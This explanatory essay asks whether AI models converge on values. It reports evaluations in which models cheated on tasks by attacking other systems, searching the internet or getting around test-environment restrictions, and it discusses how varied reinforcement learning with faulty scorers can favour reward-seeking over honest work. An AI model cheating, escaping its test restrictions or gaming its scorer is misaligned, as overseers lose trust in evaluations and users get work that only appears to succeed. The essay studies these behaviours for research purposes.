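GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 can both write software and explain why cheating is wrong. Yet one cheated more than sixty times as often as the other, so what they have in common doesn't lead them to behave alike.

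The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models. This could be evidence that smarter systems are converging on honesty. But GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, cheated almost as rarely as GPT-6.2 Astra, as one would expect if the developer's training mattered more than the model's ability.

The UK's AI Security Institute came to a similar view after testing earlier models on cybersecurity tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from 475 runs of each model: 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 for Claude 4.7 Opus. Chance could easily produce gaps of two or three points in samples of this size, so the three OpenAI models show no clear trend. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to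 cheat* quotes the institute's conclusion that cheating depends substantially on the details of training, not only on raw capability. The GPT-5 models cheated mostly by attacking other systems and searching the internet, while the Claude models got around the restrictions on their test environment.

But different rates of cheating don't prove that models have different values. Suppose two models both cheat whenever they can't finish a task honestly. If one can't finish half its tasks and the other can't finish one in a hundred, they will cheat 50 per cent and 1 per cent of the time, even though they follow the same policy. Models may also disagree about what the rules allow. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time and often said it was permitted. Some may have misunderstood the rules, which would be a difference of opinion, not of values.

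### Where the agreement comes from

Besides insight, the likely causes of agreement between models are shared text, copying and similar training. Mazeika and colleagues suspect shared text, since large models all learn from overlapping collections of books and web pages. Larger models also learn more of this text, so their answers could become more alike as they improve. This would explain why more capable models agree more, and why models share clichés and mistakes as well as facts.

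Models that agree because they learned from the same text can still be agreeing on a human insight. If two models learn a mathematical proof from a book and both accept it, they agree partly because a mathematician understood the proof. The same could be true of a moral belief, but books also contain prejudices, and agreement between models doesn't show whether they have learned an insight or a prejudice.

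Copying happens when developers train a model on another model's answers, or when chatbot text on the web ends up in later training data. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and contamination by machine-written text as possible causes of their results, but they couldn't check because companies keep training details private. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs of models from the same developer, which removes the most obvious copying but not copying between companies.

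Similar training is the remaining possibility. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score its answers and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If several companies reward politeness, caution and tidy summaries, their models will probably become alike in these ways.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, choose the reward for each of its own answers, with no outside scorer. Most of the prompts were questions about the model itself or moral dilemmas. Zhong ran this 60 times with the same prompts in the same order, and every run had a different result. Some versions claimed to have feelings, one kind expressed love for the universe, and another said its own answers deserved full marks.

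This is a toy experiment on a weak model, as Zhong says. A much more capable model might reflect more sensibly and reach fewer different conclusions. But all 60 runs began with the same model, text and questions, and they still didn't agree once the model judged itself.

### Varied training and seeking reward

Reinforcement learning could also make models alike without any developer intending it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait, such as a tendency to cheat, more or less common during reinforcement learning. The variety of the training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, a forum post based on a toy mathematical model, proposes that more varied training makes a model more likely to end up seeking reward.

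A simplified model shows how such selection works. Let p be the share of a model's attempts that show some trait, R₁ the average score of attempts with the trait and R₀ the average score of those without it. Each round of training changes p by about

Δp = η × p × (1 − p) × (R₁ − R₀)

where η measures how strongly training responds to scores. If p is 0.1, η is 0.5, and attempts with the trait score 0.8 against 0.6 for the others, the trait's share rises from 10 to 10.9 per cent in one round. This resembles selection among rival agents, except that the rivals are habits within one model.

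Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they all involve one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can earn reward in all 10,000. If the developer splits them evenly among 100 kinds of task, each narrow trick can earn reward in only 100 attempts, but the habit of working out what the scorer will reward and supplying it can still earn reward in all 10,000. Variety therefore weakens the narrow tricks without weakening the general habit.

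Following instructions is a general habit too, and it earns as much reward as seeking reward does, as long as the scorer rewards what the user asked for. But if the scorer makes mistakes, such as giving full marks for code that only appears to work, a model that seeks reward will score higher than one that tries to help the user. Varied training might therefore favour seeking reward over honest work, but only if the scoring is faulty.

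In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for reward-seeking to take over. Each tenfold fall in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each version that its scorer wanted one thing and some other authority, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the scorer. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried a similar experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. That was one person's course project on one model, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests the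 effect isn't universal.

If varied training did make all models seek reward, their training would have made them more alike, whether or not they had discovered anything about what is worth wanting. They also might not share a goal, since each could want high marks from its own scorer, just as each agent under Roko's proposal could want energy for itself.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

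The existing studies compare models that companies had already built, so text, training and capability all vary together. To separate their effects, researchers could build the models themselves. They would need two collections of text with no shared documents and no machine-written material, and two reinforcement learning programmes with different tasks and scorers. They would train small, medium and large models on every combination, several times each, without training any model on another's answers.

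They could then measure agreement on questions with carefully checked answers, on shared mistakes, and on hard choices such as the park and the library. If only one cause were at work, the large models' agreement about the hard choices would follow one of these patterns:

| What two large models share | If insight is the cause | If shared text is the cause | If similar training is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
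| Text and training | High | High | High |
| Text only | High | High | Low |
| Training only | High | Low | High |
| Neither | High | Low | Low |

The last row matters most. If models that shared neither text nor training agreed more on hard choices as they grew larger, but not on mistakes, insight would become a much better explanation for their agreement. To test for copying, researchers could give one model an unusual preference, train another on its answers to unrelated questions, and see whether the second model acquired the preference.

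But models trained on separate collections of human writing still learn from humans. A model trained on Portuguese novels and one trained on Korean newspapers might agree that cruelty is bad because nearly all human societies disapprove of at least some cruelty. Shared human values could therefore explain high agreement in the last row, so it wouldn't show that every intelligent mind would reach the same view.

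A further test could therefore use models that start with opposite values. Researchers could train one group to prefer saving forests to saving jobs and another to prefer the reverse, then improve both groups' reasoning with unrelated mathematics and science problems. If the argument for convergence is right, the gap between the groups should shrink as they become more capable. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the gap could remain, with each group becoming better at defending its own side.

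The gap could also shrink because the extra training made the models forget what they had learned earlier. To test this, the researchers would need a third group that started with a pointless preference, such as liking prime numbers of pebbles, and a fourth that received equally long training that did not improve its reasoning. If the forest and jobs groups moved towards each other only when their reasoning improved, forgetting would be a poor explanation.

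Such an experiment would be expensive with the largest models, though researchers could start with small ones. Goel and colleagues also point out that nobody yet has a good way to make models less similar without making them less capable. Training two models on separate, smaller collections of text might make both weaker, and researchers would then have to work out whether the models disagreed because they were trained on different text or because neither was trained on enough.
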